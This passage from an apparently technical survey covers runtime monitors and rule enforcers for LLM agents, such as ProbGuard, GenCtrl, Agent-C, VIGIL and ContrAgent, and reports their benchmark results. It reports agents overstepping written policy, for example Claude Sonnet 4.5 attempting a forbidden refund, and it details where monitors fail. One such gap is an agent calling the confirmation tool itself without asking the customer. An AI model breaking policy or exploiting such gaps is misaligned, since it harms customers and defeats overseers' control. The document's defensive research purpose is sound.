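The monitor stops the agent when its chance of staying safe falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. In the earlier example, that chance is 0.85 in Working and 0.51 in Risky. With a threshold of 0.7, equivalent to a maximum risk of 0.3, the monitor stops the agent only in Risky. With a threshold of 0.9 it stops the agent at the first step, and with 0.5 it never stops the agent.

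### What the statistical bound covers

Estimates from a few runs can be badly wrong. In 30 runs, the example agent would pass through Risky about 11 times. There is a 12% chance that two or fewer of those visits lead straight to a violation. The risk from Risky, estimated with plain frequencies, would then be below 0.3 even if every other probability were right, so the monitor would never intervene.

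ProbGuard addresses this with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, which gives the number of observations needed for a chosen accuracy ε and failure chance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the sample produces a chain whose probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. An estimated risk of 0.49 would be enough to conclude that the true risk exceeds 0.3, but an estimate of 0.35 would not.

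Wang and Wei calculate that this accuracy requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The same bound is impractical for driving, because the learned chain keeps the car in the same state in over 99.9% of steps, and tiny errors in the rare transitions can greatly change the predicted outcome. For driving they use a weaker bound, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs but treats unobserved transitions as impossible. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so none of the results below has the statistical guarantee. They acknowledge this and say they aimed to test whether the monitor is useful with little data.

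Even with enough runs, the bound covers only sampling error. It assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the expert's states. If the agent becomes more careless each time it returns to Risky, no single probability for that state is correct, and more data won't help. The bound also doesn't show that a warning will change what the agent does.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper limits on the probability of violating security rules that depend on fallible components, such as a detector of personal data. These limits hold however the components' errors are correlated, but they depend on knowing how often each component fails.

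### Results in driving and in the household

The driving system in the first experiment was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. The experiment therefore tests the monitor but provides little evidence about language-model agents. Three of the four rules had deadlines. One, for example, required the car to stop within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light at a stop line. ProbGuard combines the Markov chain with a countdown for each deadline, so that a missed deadline becomes a state the chain can reach.

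The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and in three scenarios the lead was under a second. A single check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest of these warnings would be useless. The monitor raised no false alarms on safe journeys at this threshold, but it did on 75% of them at 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest lead to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised an alarm on every safe journey.

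The household experiment did use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024, which acted in a simulated home.

| Response when the chance of staying safe is too low | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
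| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.63% to 14.07%, a cut of 65.37%, and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Dantas and colleagues cite that cut in their review when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3 preserved about as many completed tasks but left twice as much unsafe behaviour, so the model evidently made some use of the warnings. The improvement is real, but about one run in seven remained unsafe, so this is far from a guarantee of safety. The experiment also covered only one rather weak model.

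### When the model, prompt or environment changes

Changing the language model or rewording the prompt can change the action the agent chooses in any state. Gross and colleagues' result then no longer applies, and the user has to rebuild the Markov chain. In their small tasks, building the chain usually took seconds or minutes, but it took over four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

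A change of environment can invalidate the result even if the policy stays the same. Gross took six networks that were certain to complete two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four were still certain to finish. The other two had no chance of completing the third job because they failed in states after the second job, where the original check had ended.

Improving a policy's accuracy can also make it violate a rule it used to satisfy. One network satisfied, with probability 1, a rule against carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. A revision then raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the rule fell to 0. A test that measured only accuracy would have shown a large improvement. Storm detected the failure, and one further revision repaired it.

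An outdated learned chain is harder to notice, because the monitor still produces probabilities. Suppose a new model in the example finishes from Working with probability 0.65, becomes Risky with probability 0.3 and violates immediately with probability 0.05. The old chain has no direct route from Working to a violation, so its risk estimate for Working stays at 0.15. The monitor stops the agent only in Risky, and 5% of runs end in a violation without any warning. An outdated chain can also overestimate risk. If the new model violates from Risky with probability 0.05 instead of 0.4, the true risk there is only 7%, but the monitor still stops 30% of runs.

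A new prompt has the same effect, and ProbGuard's own warnings change the prompt and, if they work, the agent's behaviour. The system learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it during use, so its estimates after a warning describe an agent that hasn't received one. The expert's questions may also be incomplete for a new environment or tool. For example, questions about the stove can classify a kitchen as safe when a gas heater has set it on fire. Wang and Wei learned a separate chain for each task or scenario and don't report testing a chain on a different task or model.

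### Learning while the agent runs

One remedy is to keep updating the model while the agent runs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that records every tool call, updates a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies and regularly uses Storm to recalculate the probability of success or failure. If a probability crosses a set limit, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response. Koohestani connected a prototype to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. A developer still has to define the states by hand, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The paper shows that the connection works but does not measure whether the monitor prevents any failures.

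Updating corrects the estimates eventually, but it can be slow. Suppose the monitor has recorded 1,000 visits to Working without a direct violation when the new model arrives with its 5% rate. The next 100 visits will produce about five such violations. If old and new visits count equally, the estimate is then 5/1,100, or less than 0.5%. Discarding old data would speed this up but make the estimates noisier. In either case, the estimate for a previously unseen transition rises only after it has happened. If that transition deletes a database or misdirects a payment, the harm is done before the estimate changes. Koohestani acknowledges that monitoring cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. A supervisor whose guarantee holds for every proposal the model might make, like the Petri-net supervisor in a later section, doesn't have to learn from violations.

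AgentGuard uses a decision process and reports the highest probability of success over all possible choices of tool. An agent that chooses badly may have a much lower probability of success. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, similarly suggest a warning when the *lowest* probability of failure is too high. If a state offers one harmless tool and one that causes a failure half of the time, the lowest probability is zero, even for an agent that always picks the second tool. To predict what a particular agent will do, the monitor has to include how often that agent chooses each tool.

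TriCEGAR removes some of the manual work by learning the states from traces. To do this, it finds the conditions that best predict the next tool call, such as whether the agent has already written a file. It also flags runs that are improbable under the learned model, which could reveal a change in behaviour before any violation occurs. In a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered sequences of file operations, it detected unusual lengths and unusual proportions of reading and writing. It also raised many false alarms about the proportions, apparently because some of the learned states lumped different situations together. The researchers intend to split such states automatically, but the prototype cannot do this yet.

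## How far prompts can steer a model: Apple's reachability tests

ProbGuard's warnings can prevent a violation only if text in the prompt changes what the model does next. A company that writes "always authenticate the customer first" in its agent's instructions relies on the same thing. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, January 2026), by researchers at Apple and two universities, presents a way to test how far this works. It uses control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to estimate which outputs a user can get from a model by prompting it. The paper calls this property controllability, meaning steerability, which has nothing to do with refusing actions.

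### A dialogue as a control system

A control system has a state, inputs that change the state, and a measured output. In a dialogue, the initial state x₀ is the text that opens the conversation, and each later state x_t is the model's reply at turn t. The inputs u₀, u₁, … are the user's messages. A fixed program, the *readout map*, turns each reply into a measurement y_t, such as its length in characters.

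Suppose the user asks for a string of five characters. The model answers "A string", which has eight. The user points this out, and the model answers "Cake". After another correction, it answers "Cakes". The measurements are 8, 4 and 5, so the user has reached the target at turn 3.

The *reachable set* from a starting prompt x₀ after t turns contains every value y for which some sequence of inputs u₀, …, u_{t−1} gives y_t = y. A system is *controllable* on a target set if, after some number of turns, the reachable set from every starting prompt equals that target set. If the user can get five characters after "Hi", "Hello" and an empty opening but not after "Hey", the system is not controllable on any set that contains the value 5. Because a single starting prompt can rule out controllability, Cheng and colleagues use a weaker version, the *α-controllable set*, which contains the values reachable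 from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts. With α = 0.25, this set includes the value 5, which is reachable from three of the four openings.

Neither definition requires the model to do what the user asked. If a request for four characters always produced six and a request for six always produced four, both lengths would be reachable. How well the result matches the request is a separate property, called *calibration*. In one test on image generators, two models covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1.

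### Why the outputs go into bins

A language model builds text from a finite vocabulary. With V tokens, there are at most V^τ texts of τ tokens, so texts of every length could in principle be put into a single numbered list. The set of measurements they can produce is therefore *countable*, even for a formality score that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The numbers in that interval are uncountable, so almost every exact score is out of reach for any model, but this fact has no practical use.

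To allow for near misses, the tester chooses a tolerance γ and divides the range into bins of that width. With γ = 0.1, formality has ten bins, and the tester checks whether the user can get a text in each. Categories such as "even" and "odd" can serve as bins themselves.

### The number of dialogues needed

Nobody can try every possible input, so the method samples inputs from a chosen distribution, runs each dialogue for t turns and records the bin of the result. Suppose the tester runs m independent dialogues from one starting prompt, with

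m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

Here N is the number of bins, p is the probability below which a bin counts as negligible, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the results include every bin whose probability is p or more.

If a bin has probability at least p, the chance that all m dialogues miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives m ≥ log(δ/N)/log(1 − p). For N = 20, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is log(0.0025)/log(0.95) = 116.8, so 117 dialogues are enough. The proof assumes nothing about the model, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of turns.

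Cheng and colleagues tested the guarantee by repeating the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, with formality divided into ten bins. The formula requires 104 samples, and the guarantee held as often as promised, though about 40 would have been enough in this case.

To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats the sampling from many starting prompts and keeps only the bins that appear for all of them. With ten bins and the experiments' settings (α = 0.1 and 95% confidence overall), 59 starting prompts with 214 dialogues each would be enough, or about 12,600 dialogues in total. If fewer than 90% of starting prompts can produce a value, that value has less than a 0.2% chance of appearing for all 59.

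This rule often excludes values that only just qualify. A value that 95% of starting prompts can produce belongs in the 0.1-controllable set, but has only about a 5% chance of appearing for all 59 prompts. The paper is therefore wrong to state that the estimate never omits a value that belongs in the set. Full coverage is strong evidence that users can steer the model, but a gap may be due to a single starting prompt that failed to produce the value.

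### What "not reachable" means

If none of the 117 dialogues lands in a bin, the tester may conclude that the bin has a probability below 5% under the tested distribution of inputs. The bin may still be reachable, since a bin with a probability of 1% has a 31% chance of staying empty in 117 dialogues.

A lower p makes the test more sensitive but also more expensive. For a test of toxicity scores with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 5,073 dialogues. (The paper gives 2,204 for this example, apparently through mixing natural and base-10 logarithms. With that number, the bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88% instead of 5%.)

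The choice of inputs can completely change how steerable a model appears. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used optimisation algorithms to search for effective prompts instead of sampling ordinary ones. They tested three models on passages from Wikipedia and found that prompts of at most ten tokens could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. Sometimes four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. An attacker can search for such prompts, even though a random sample of ordinary requests would hardly ever include one.

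### The experiments on language models

The main experiments used three small open models, which always chose the most likely next token. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings. The user's first message asked for a randomly chosen target value and, in some runs, included five worked examples. Later messages followed a template that repeated the target, gave the measured value and pointed out the error. The table shows how much of the target range the estimated controllable set covered after five turns in the runs with worked examples.

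| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a formality from 0 to 1 | not all | all | all |
| An even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| A sentence with an average word length of 2 to 10 | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Without examples, no model covered the whole formality range within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, a single turn with five examples achieved more than five turns of feedback without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the five turns of feedback achieved more. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) found the same lean towards formal text in nine models, which scored 99.2% on a combined measure of success and relevance when prompted for formal text and 41.5% when prompted for informal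 text.

The recorded dialogues show how the examples helped. When asked for a text that was 25.65% formal, Qwen3-4B adapted the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about the weather, which scored 12.27%. After one correction, its next complaint scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it kept overshooting. It told someone to proceed to a location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and then "at once" again, scoring about 99.6% each time. These replies still count as reaching the target because they are within the tolerance of 10 percentage points.

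Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, since no model or way of prompting worked on every task. Qwen3-4B had perfect results with even and odd numbers but covered only 7% of the range for word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The strict rule for starting prompts probably exaggerates some failures, such as SmolLM3-3B's on even and odd numbers, where its answers were usually right. The word-length prompt also wrongly gave "Stop redistribution!" as an example of a ten-letter average, when its average is nine.

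Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality range without examples. But the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Today's leading models may well do much better on such tasks, so the percentages are less informative than the finding that success on one task doesn't predict success on another.

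The results also depend on how the model is controlled. *DIAL* (2026) notes that prompting does not reliably set how strongly a model follows an instruction. It adds a small network that adjusts the model's internal activity according to a number the user chooses, and expression of the requested concept rose steadily with that number.

### The November 2026 follow-up

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, November 2026), a tutorial on control theory for generative models, includes the formality test but reports no new experiment. It uses the earlier result for Gemma3-4B without examples, where the controllable set covered barely half of the range after five turns. It describes the rest of the range as a region into which no permitted sequence of interventions can push the output. But in the original experiment, the same model covered the whole range when the first message contained five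 examples, so the gap depends on how the model was prompted.

Amo Alonso and Pavone also suggest that regulators could use such certificates, which they think hold independently of any particular distribution of prompts. But according to the original paper, the guarantees apply only to one distribution of inputs, one readout map and one distribution of starting prompts. The original paper is right, because its proof begins by sampling from those distributions. A regulator would have to specify all three, because a company could otherwise pass by choosing easy ones.

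### What the tests establish for an agent

For the refund agent, the test could measure whether the model requests a refund before authentication, with two bins, "yes" and "no". Suppose the test shows that both bins are reachable from nearly every opening. The company then knows that some inputs lead to the right behaviour and others to the wrong one. High steerability is a danger if customers can supply the inputs that lead to the wrong behaviour. A reachability result shows only that some input leads to a value, so it can't guarantee safety, which has to hold for every input.

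An empty "yes" bin is more reassuring, but it has the same limits as any test that finds no failures. With two bins, 72 dialogues are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the model requests an early refund in fewer than 5% of conversations. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 369,000 dialogues. The result is a statistical guarantee about the model's choices and does not prevent any action.

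In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead put a filter between the model and its tools and calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the model requests. The limit still holds if the model is replaced, provided that a short list of yes-or-no facts captures everything that affects the outcome of an action.

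Five-turn dialogues are also much shorter than most agents' runs. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, benchmark tasks range from about 20 rounds of interaction to more than 400 tool calls, and performance falls steeply as tasks get longer and constraints accumulate. Prompts can lose some of their effect within 20 turns. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a system prompt told Qwen3-8B to express a certain concept, and the share of replies that did so fluently fell from 91% to 71% over that span. Such a decline may not continue indefinitely. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. But prohibitions such as "no refund before authentication" may be especially vulnerable if, as the title of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints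 Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) states, they fade while positive instructions last.

The dialogues were easier than an agent's work in other ways too. After each wrong answer, the user told the model exactly how far it was from the target, whereas a tool returns an order record or an error message. The openings were unrelated to the task, and Cheng and colleagues note that this avoided a known difficulty, because models take longer to steer when earlier text conflicts with the request. An agent regularly reads messages and web pages that may conflict with its instructions.

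The sampling method would work for agents, since the formula is the same for any number of turns. But each sample would be a complete run, and the tester would have to restore files, accounts and databases to the same state before each one. At 400 tool calls per run, the 12,600 runs calculated above would take about five million calls, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

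## Ordering rules enforced during generation: Agent-C

An instruction in the prompt can make a forbidden tool call less likely, but the model can still write one. Software that checks each call before it runs can discard a forbidden one and have the model write another, so the agent can continue its task. Agent-C, published in December 2025 by a team centred at the University of Illinois, does this for rules about order, such as "authenticate before refunding". Its rules can also compare data from different calls, which the three-state refund automaton could not do.

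### An earlier use of automata: Formal-LLM

A similar method already existed for plans. In 2024, models often wrote plans that could not run, for example because they passed text to a tool that needs an image. *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) has the developer write a grammar that specifies which inputs and outputs fit together. Software turns the grammar into a *pushdown automaton*, a finite automaton with a stack that keeps track of the inputs the plan still has to supply. The stack is necessary because a tool such as visual question answering takes both an image and a text, and each may come from other tools, so the plan is a tree rather than a sequence.

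At each step, the automaton determines which choices are valid, and the prompt lists only those. Since a plan may use each tool only once, planning can reach a dead end where the plan needs an input that no remaining tool can produce. The software then goes back to the most recent step with an untried option.

All the resulting plans were valid, compared with 76% for GPT-4 with examples in its prompt and 53% without them. But on tasks whose final output was text, GPT-4's results were less similar to the expected answer with the grammar (a score of 0.51) than with examples alone (0.63). Each plan was also complete before any tool ran, so no rule could depend on a tool's result, such as whether authentication had succeeded.

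### A rule with data in it

Agent-C works during the run, when those results are available. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace that records each call's tool name, arguments and output, along with any relevant facts from the tool's own records just before the call. The rule language has five basic forms.

- *Before*(P, Q): whenever the agent calls P, it must have called Q earlier.
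- *After*(P, Q): whenever the agent calls P, it must call Q later.
- *Seq*(P, Q): the agent must call P and, at some later point, Q.
- *Forall*(P): every call of P must meet a stated condition.
- *Exists*(P): at least one call of P must meet a stated condition.

Each form can include conditions on the data, and developers can combine rules with "and", "or" and "not". *Before* suits the refund rule because, unlike *Seq*, it does not require authentication in runs without a refund.

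One of the published rules protects customers' order details. Suppose Anna has given her email address, and the agent now tries to look up one of Boris's orders.

| Position | Call | Output | Owner of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_user_id_by_email(Anna's address) | anna_17 | not applicable |
| 2 (proposed) | get_order_details(order 22) | not yet known | boris_40 |

Agent-C translates the rule into *first-order logic*, which can make statements about "every" and "some" position in the trace:

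∀t [ tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ "Error: user not found" ∧ output(t′) = owner(t) ∧ exists(t) ) ]

Here owner(t) is the customer the order belongs to, and exists(t) means that the order exists. The formula allows an order lookup only after that order's owner has been successfully identified. The only call before position 2 is at position 1, so the rule holds at position 2 only if anna_17 = boris_40. This is false, so Agent-C rejects the call. It would accept the call if order 22 belonged to Anna.

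A rule over tool names alone could not distinguish these two cases, because in both the agent identifies a customer and then looks up an order. It would even accept a lookup after the identification tool had returned "user not found". The same comparison can protect actions that change an account, by requiring the owner of the refunded or cancelled order to match the customer the agent identified.

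In these tests, however, knowing a customer's email address counts as identification, so a stranger who knows Anna's address can see her orders without violating the rule.

### What the solver checks

Agent-C combines the rules with a description of the trace into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"). An SMT solver determines whether any values can make a formula true, including formulas that involve arithmetic and text. The calls already made and the proposed call are fixed, but the rest of the run is open. If the formula is satisfiable, at least one continuation obeys all the rules, and the call may go ahead.

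Requiring *every* continuation to obey the rules would be too strict, since almost any run could still go wrong later. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. Just after it opens a file, the trace does not yet satisfy the rule, but the agent can still close the file. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace, after which no more calls are possible. If the file is still open, the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the run ends with an error status.

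### How the model produces another call

With an open model, whose next-token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C generates a call as follows.

1. The model writes a tool's name.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts that the rules need, such as the owner of the order, through functions supplied by the tool's developers.
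4. Z3 checks the rules. If the formula is satisfiable, the software executes the call.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C *backtracks*. It deletes the call back to the start of the tool's name and lowers the chance of the same violation, and the model writes another call.
6. If a set number of attempts fail, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool that reports the error to the model, and the run continues.

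In one test, a customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera and gave the order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance with written policies, immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details. With Agent-C, the model's attempt to look up the order failed the check, so the model identified the customer first.

Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C can't backtrack with closed models. Instead, it waits for the complete call, checks it and, if necessary, prompts the model again. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, both versions achieved 100% conformance. Backtracking raised the share of retail tasks completed without a violation from 36.5% to 42.1%, and reduced output tokens by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks. In both versions, the guarantee comes from the solver checking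 each complete call before it runs, so it doesn't require access to the model's generation.

### AgentSpec and the benchmark results

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard and with AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for several kinds of agent. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In this language, the refund rule could look like this:

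```
rule @authenticate_before_refund
trigger refund
check !customer_authenticated
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec stops the agent if the customer is *not* authenticated (the exclamation mark means "not"). A rule can also make AgentSpec ask the user for approval, have a language model re-examine the action, or carry out a different action. These rules are easy to read and take milliseconds to check. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. But the rule language has no operators for earlier or later events, so a programmer has to code any check on the history into a condition such as "customer_authenticated".

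The comparison used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies, in which a language model plays the customer. It included 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They ran three open Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The conformance figures below are averages over all three models and both ordinary and adversarial tasks. The last two columns give the largest model's safe success rate on ordinary tasks.

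| Guard | Average conformance | Safe success, retail | Safe success, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% | 17.33% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% | 17.01% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% | 38.67% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 35.83% |

DynaGuard nearly doubled conformance, but with it the agent completed far fewer retail tasks than with no guard. AgentSpec did better on both measures and slightly outdid Agent-C on airline tasks, but it failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies for AgentSpec themselves, so its score also reflects how well they did so, and a more elaborate set of conditions might have caught more violations.

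Kamath and colleagues also tested two closed models from 2025, without the other guards. Agent-C raised conformance to 100% in every case.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.04% | 76.52% | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.00% | 42.00% | 43.54% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.88% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
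| GPT-5, airline | 71.33% | 38.00% | 42.84% |

Agent-C made a larger difference on the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of the 17 retail tasks and fully carried out the harmful request in five. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The model attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and transferred the customer to a human.

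Agent-C improves success on ordinary tasks only modestly. It eliminated violations that had affected 30% of Claude's airline runs, but safe success rose by only 1.5 points, about the size of the reported error. Most of the runs that had violations evidently still failed for some other reason. Low task completion after blocking is a wider problem, which a later section examines. Agent-C also made the runs slower. The largest Qwen3 model averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

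### Why conformance is 100%, and what it depends on

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its construction. It allows a tool call only if the solver has found the formula satisfiable or the call is to the harmless error tool, which no rule mentions. A run can end normally only if its complete trace satisfies every rule. Kamath and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the language model, so the guarantee about allowed actions also holds for other models. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the program implements the method correctly.

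The guarantee also holds when an agent accomplishes none of its task. *SEVerA* (2026), a system for building verified agents, checks whole lists of calls against Agent-C's policy. If the model fails to write an acceptable list, the system transfers the customer to a human, which trivially satisfies the policy.

**Correct rules.** The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Agent-C's published rule compares the payment method with the one on record, but for gift cards it only checks that the argument contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its own check, the agent could send a refund to another customer's gift card, which would satisfy the formal rule but violate the policy. A formal rule can also be too strict. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalises the enforceable part of similar policies as 45 rules, two of which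 are stricter than the original text.

Kamath and colleagues assume that tool results and database records are correct. If the identification tool returns the wrong customer or the database lists the wrong owner, the solver will reach the wrong conclusion. Kamath and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the records while Agent-C is using them. In a real shop, a warehouse might dispatch an order after Agent-C has confirmed that it is pending but before the agent cancels it.

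The policies require the customer to confirm certain actions, so the researchers added a tool that records the confirmation in the trace. The model itself calls this tool, so it could satisfy the rule without having asked the customer.

Agent-C checks only tool calls, so it relies on complete mediation, meaning that the agent must have no other way to act on the shop's systems. It doesn't check what the model writes to the customer, such as a false promise of a refund.

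No method can decide every formula of first-order logic, and the Z3 solver stops after two minutes in these experiments. If it hasn't found the formula satisfiable by then, Agent-C rejects the call. A solver failure can therefore block a permitted action but not let a forbidden one through.

Even when all of this holds, a tool's result can leave the agent with an obligation it cannot meet. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every booking, may send one only after the payment tool has returned "approved", and may attempt payment only once. It makes the booking and then tries to take the payment. The solver allows both calls because the agent can still satisfy the rules if the payment succeeds. If the bank declines the payment, the agent can no longer satisfy them, but the booking already exists.

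The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that adding a result to the trace is always harmless. That is true for rule sets that contain only prohibitions and prerequisites, but not for ones that also contain obligations. The theorem about runs that end normally still holds, because the solver still checks the complete trace, but it does not apply to the example, where the agent never reaches a normal end.

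### Finding the call at fault: VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) applied solver-based checking to *skills*, packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. Skills often come with rules written for people, and agents may carry out the skills through ordinary computer commands. VIGIL therefore converts each command into an event with named arguments before it checks any rules.

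In one example from software for self-driving cars, the agent estimates how the camera has moved, uses this estimate to identify moving objects, and hands the result to the planner. A rule requires it to validate the estimate before using it. In a recorded run, the agent validated the final result but not the estimate. A rule that only required some validation before handover would have allowed this. VIGIL's rule detects the violation because it uses a variable to require that the agent validates the same value it uses.

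When a trace breaks a rule, the solver can return a small set of conditions that contradict the recorded facts. VIGIL uses this set to identify the call at fault, here the step that used the unvalidated estimate. VIGIL's language also has more kinds of obligation than Agent-C's, including a response within a set number of events and a ban that lasts until some other event occurs. VIGIL can block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a prerequisite. It checks outstanding obligations only at the end of the run, when it can report a failure but can no longer block a call.

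In a test on 152 recorded runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 clean runs. AgentSpec found 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms. VIGIL's detection depends heavily on what the trace contains. In one run where it missed a violation, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check, but the trace recorded only the call to the script, not the steps inside it.

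Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs with published skills and confirmed that 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts were violations. One skill from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed. For safety, the researchers replaced external programs with substitutes that only logged the calls. The study therefore tested how well VIGIL detects violations, but not how agents behave after it blocks one.

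### Obligations with reminders: symbolic contract supervision

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) does more to get obligations fulfilled. Its system, ContrAgent, uses *assume-guarantee contracts*, which engineers developed for combining components into larger systems. A contract states what the agent may assume about its environment and what it must do if those assumptions hold. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the supervisor can report whether the agent or its environment broke the contract.

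ContrAgent translates each contract into finite automata like the one for refunds. It stores data such as the customer's identity separately and compares them with each new call, which keeps the automata small. On one benchmark, a check took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds, and the time per check does not grow with the length of the trace.

When an event creates an obligation, ContrAgent tells the model which action it must take. If the rule requires that action immediately, the supervisor rejects any other. If the rule sets no deadline, the supervisor reminds the model of all outstanding obligations at the end of the session and records a failure if the model still doesn't act. This helps with liveness but does not guarantee it.

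Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, which contains customer-service procedures from seven domains, including banking and healthcare. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not complete. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure in the prompt | 91% | 32% |
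| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of the model, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, but was still 98% with contracts. Success with contracts fell to 68%, because the supervisor cannot compensate for a model's lack of skill at the task. Part of the remaining 2% in safety may be due to scoring, since in the university domain the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark could not distinguish from a forbidden one.

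### Guidance through a procedure: MENTOR

An agent that knows only that its last call failed may try it again. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) therefore computes which calls would bring the agent closer to completing its procedure. It translates the procedure's ordering rules into temporal logic and then into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. At each point in the game, MENTOR marks a tool as *unsafe* if using it would break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable, and as *progressing* if using it would help to fulfil an outstanding obligation. A solver separately checks the arguments and can suggest permitted values.

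The Agent-C paper gives the example of an agent booking a business trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests checking the distance for this route.
2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so flying is allowed.
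3. The agent tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks this because nobody has given an urgent reason, and suggests economy.
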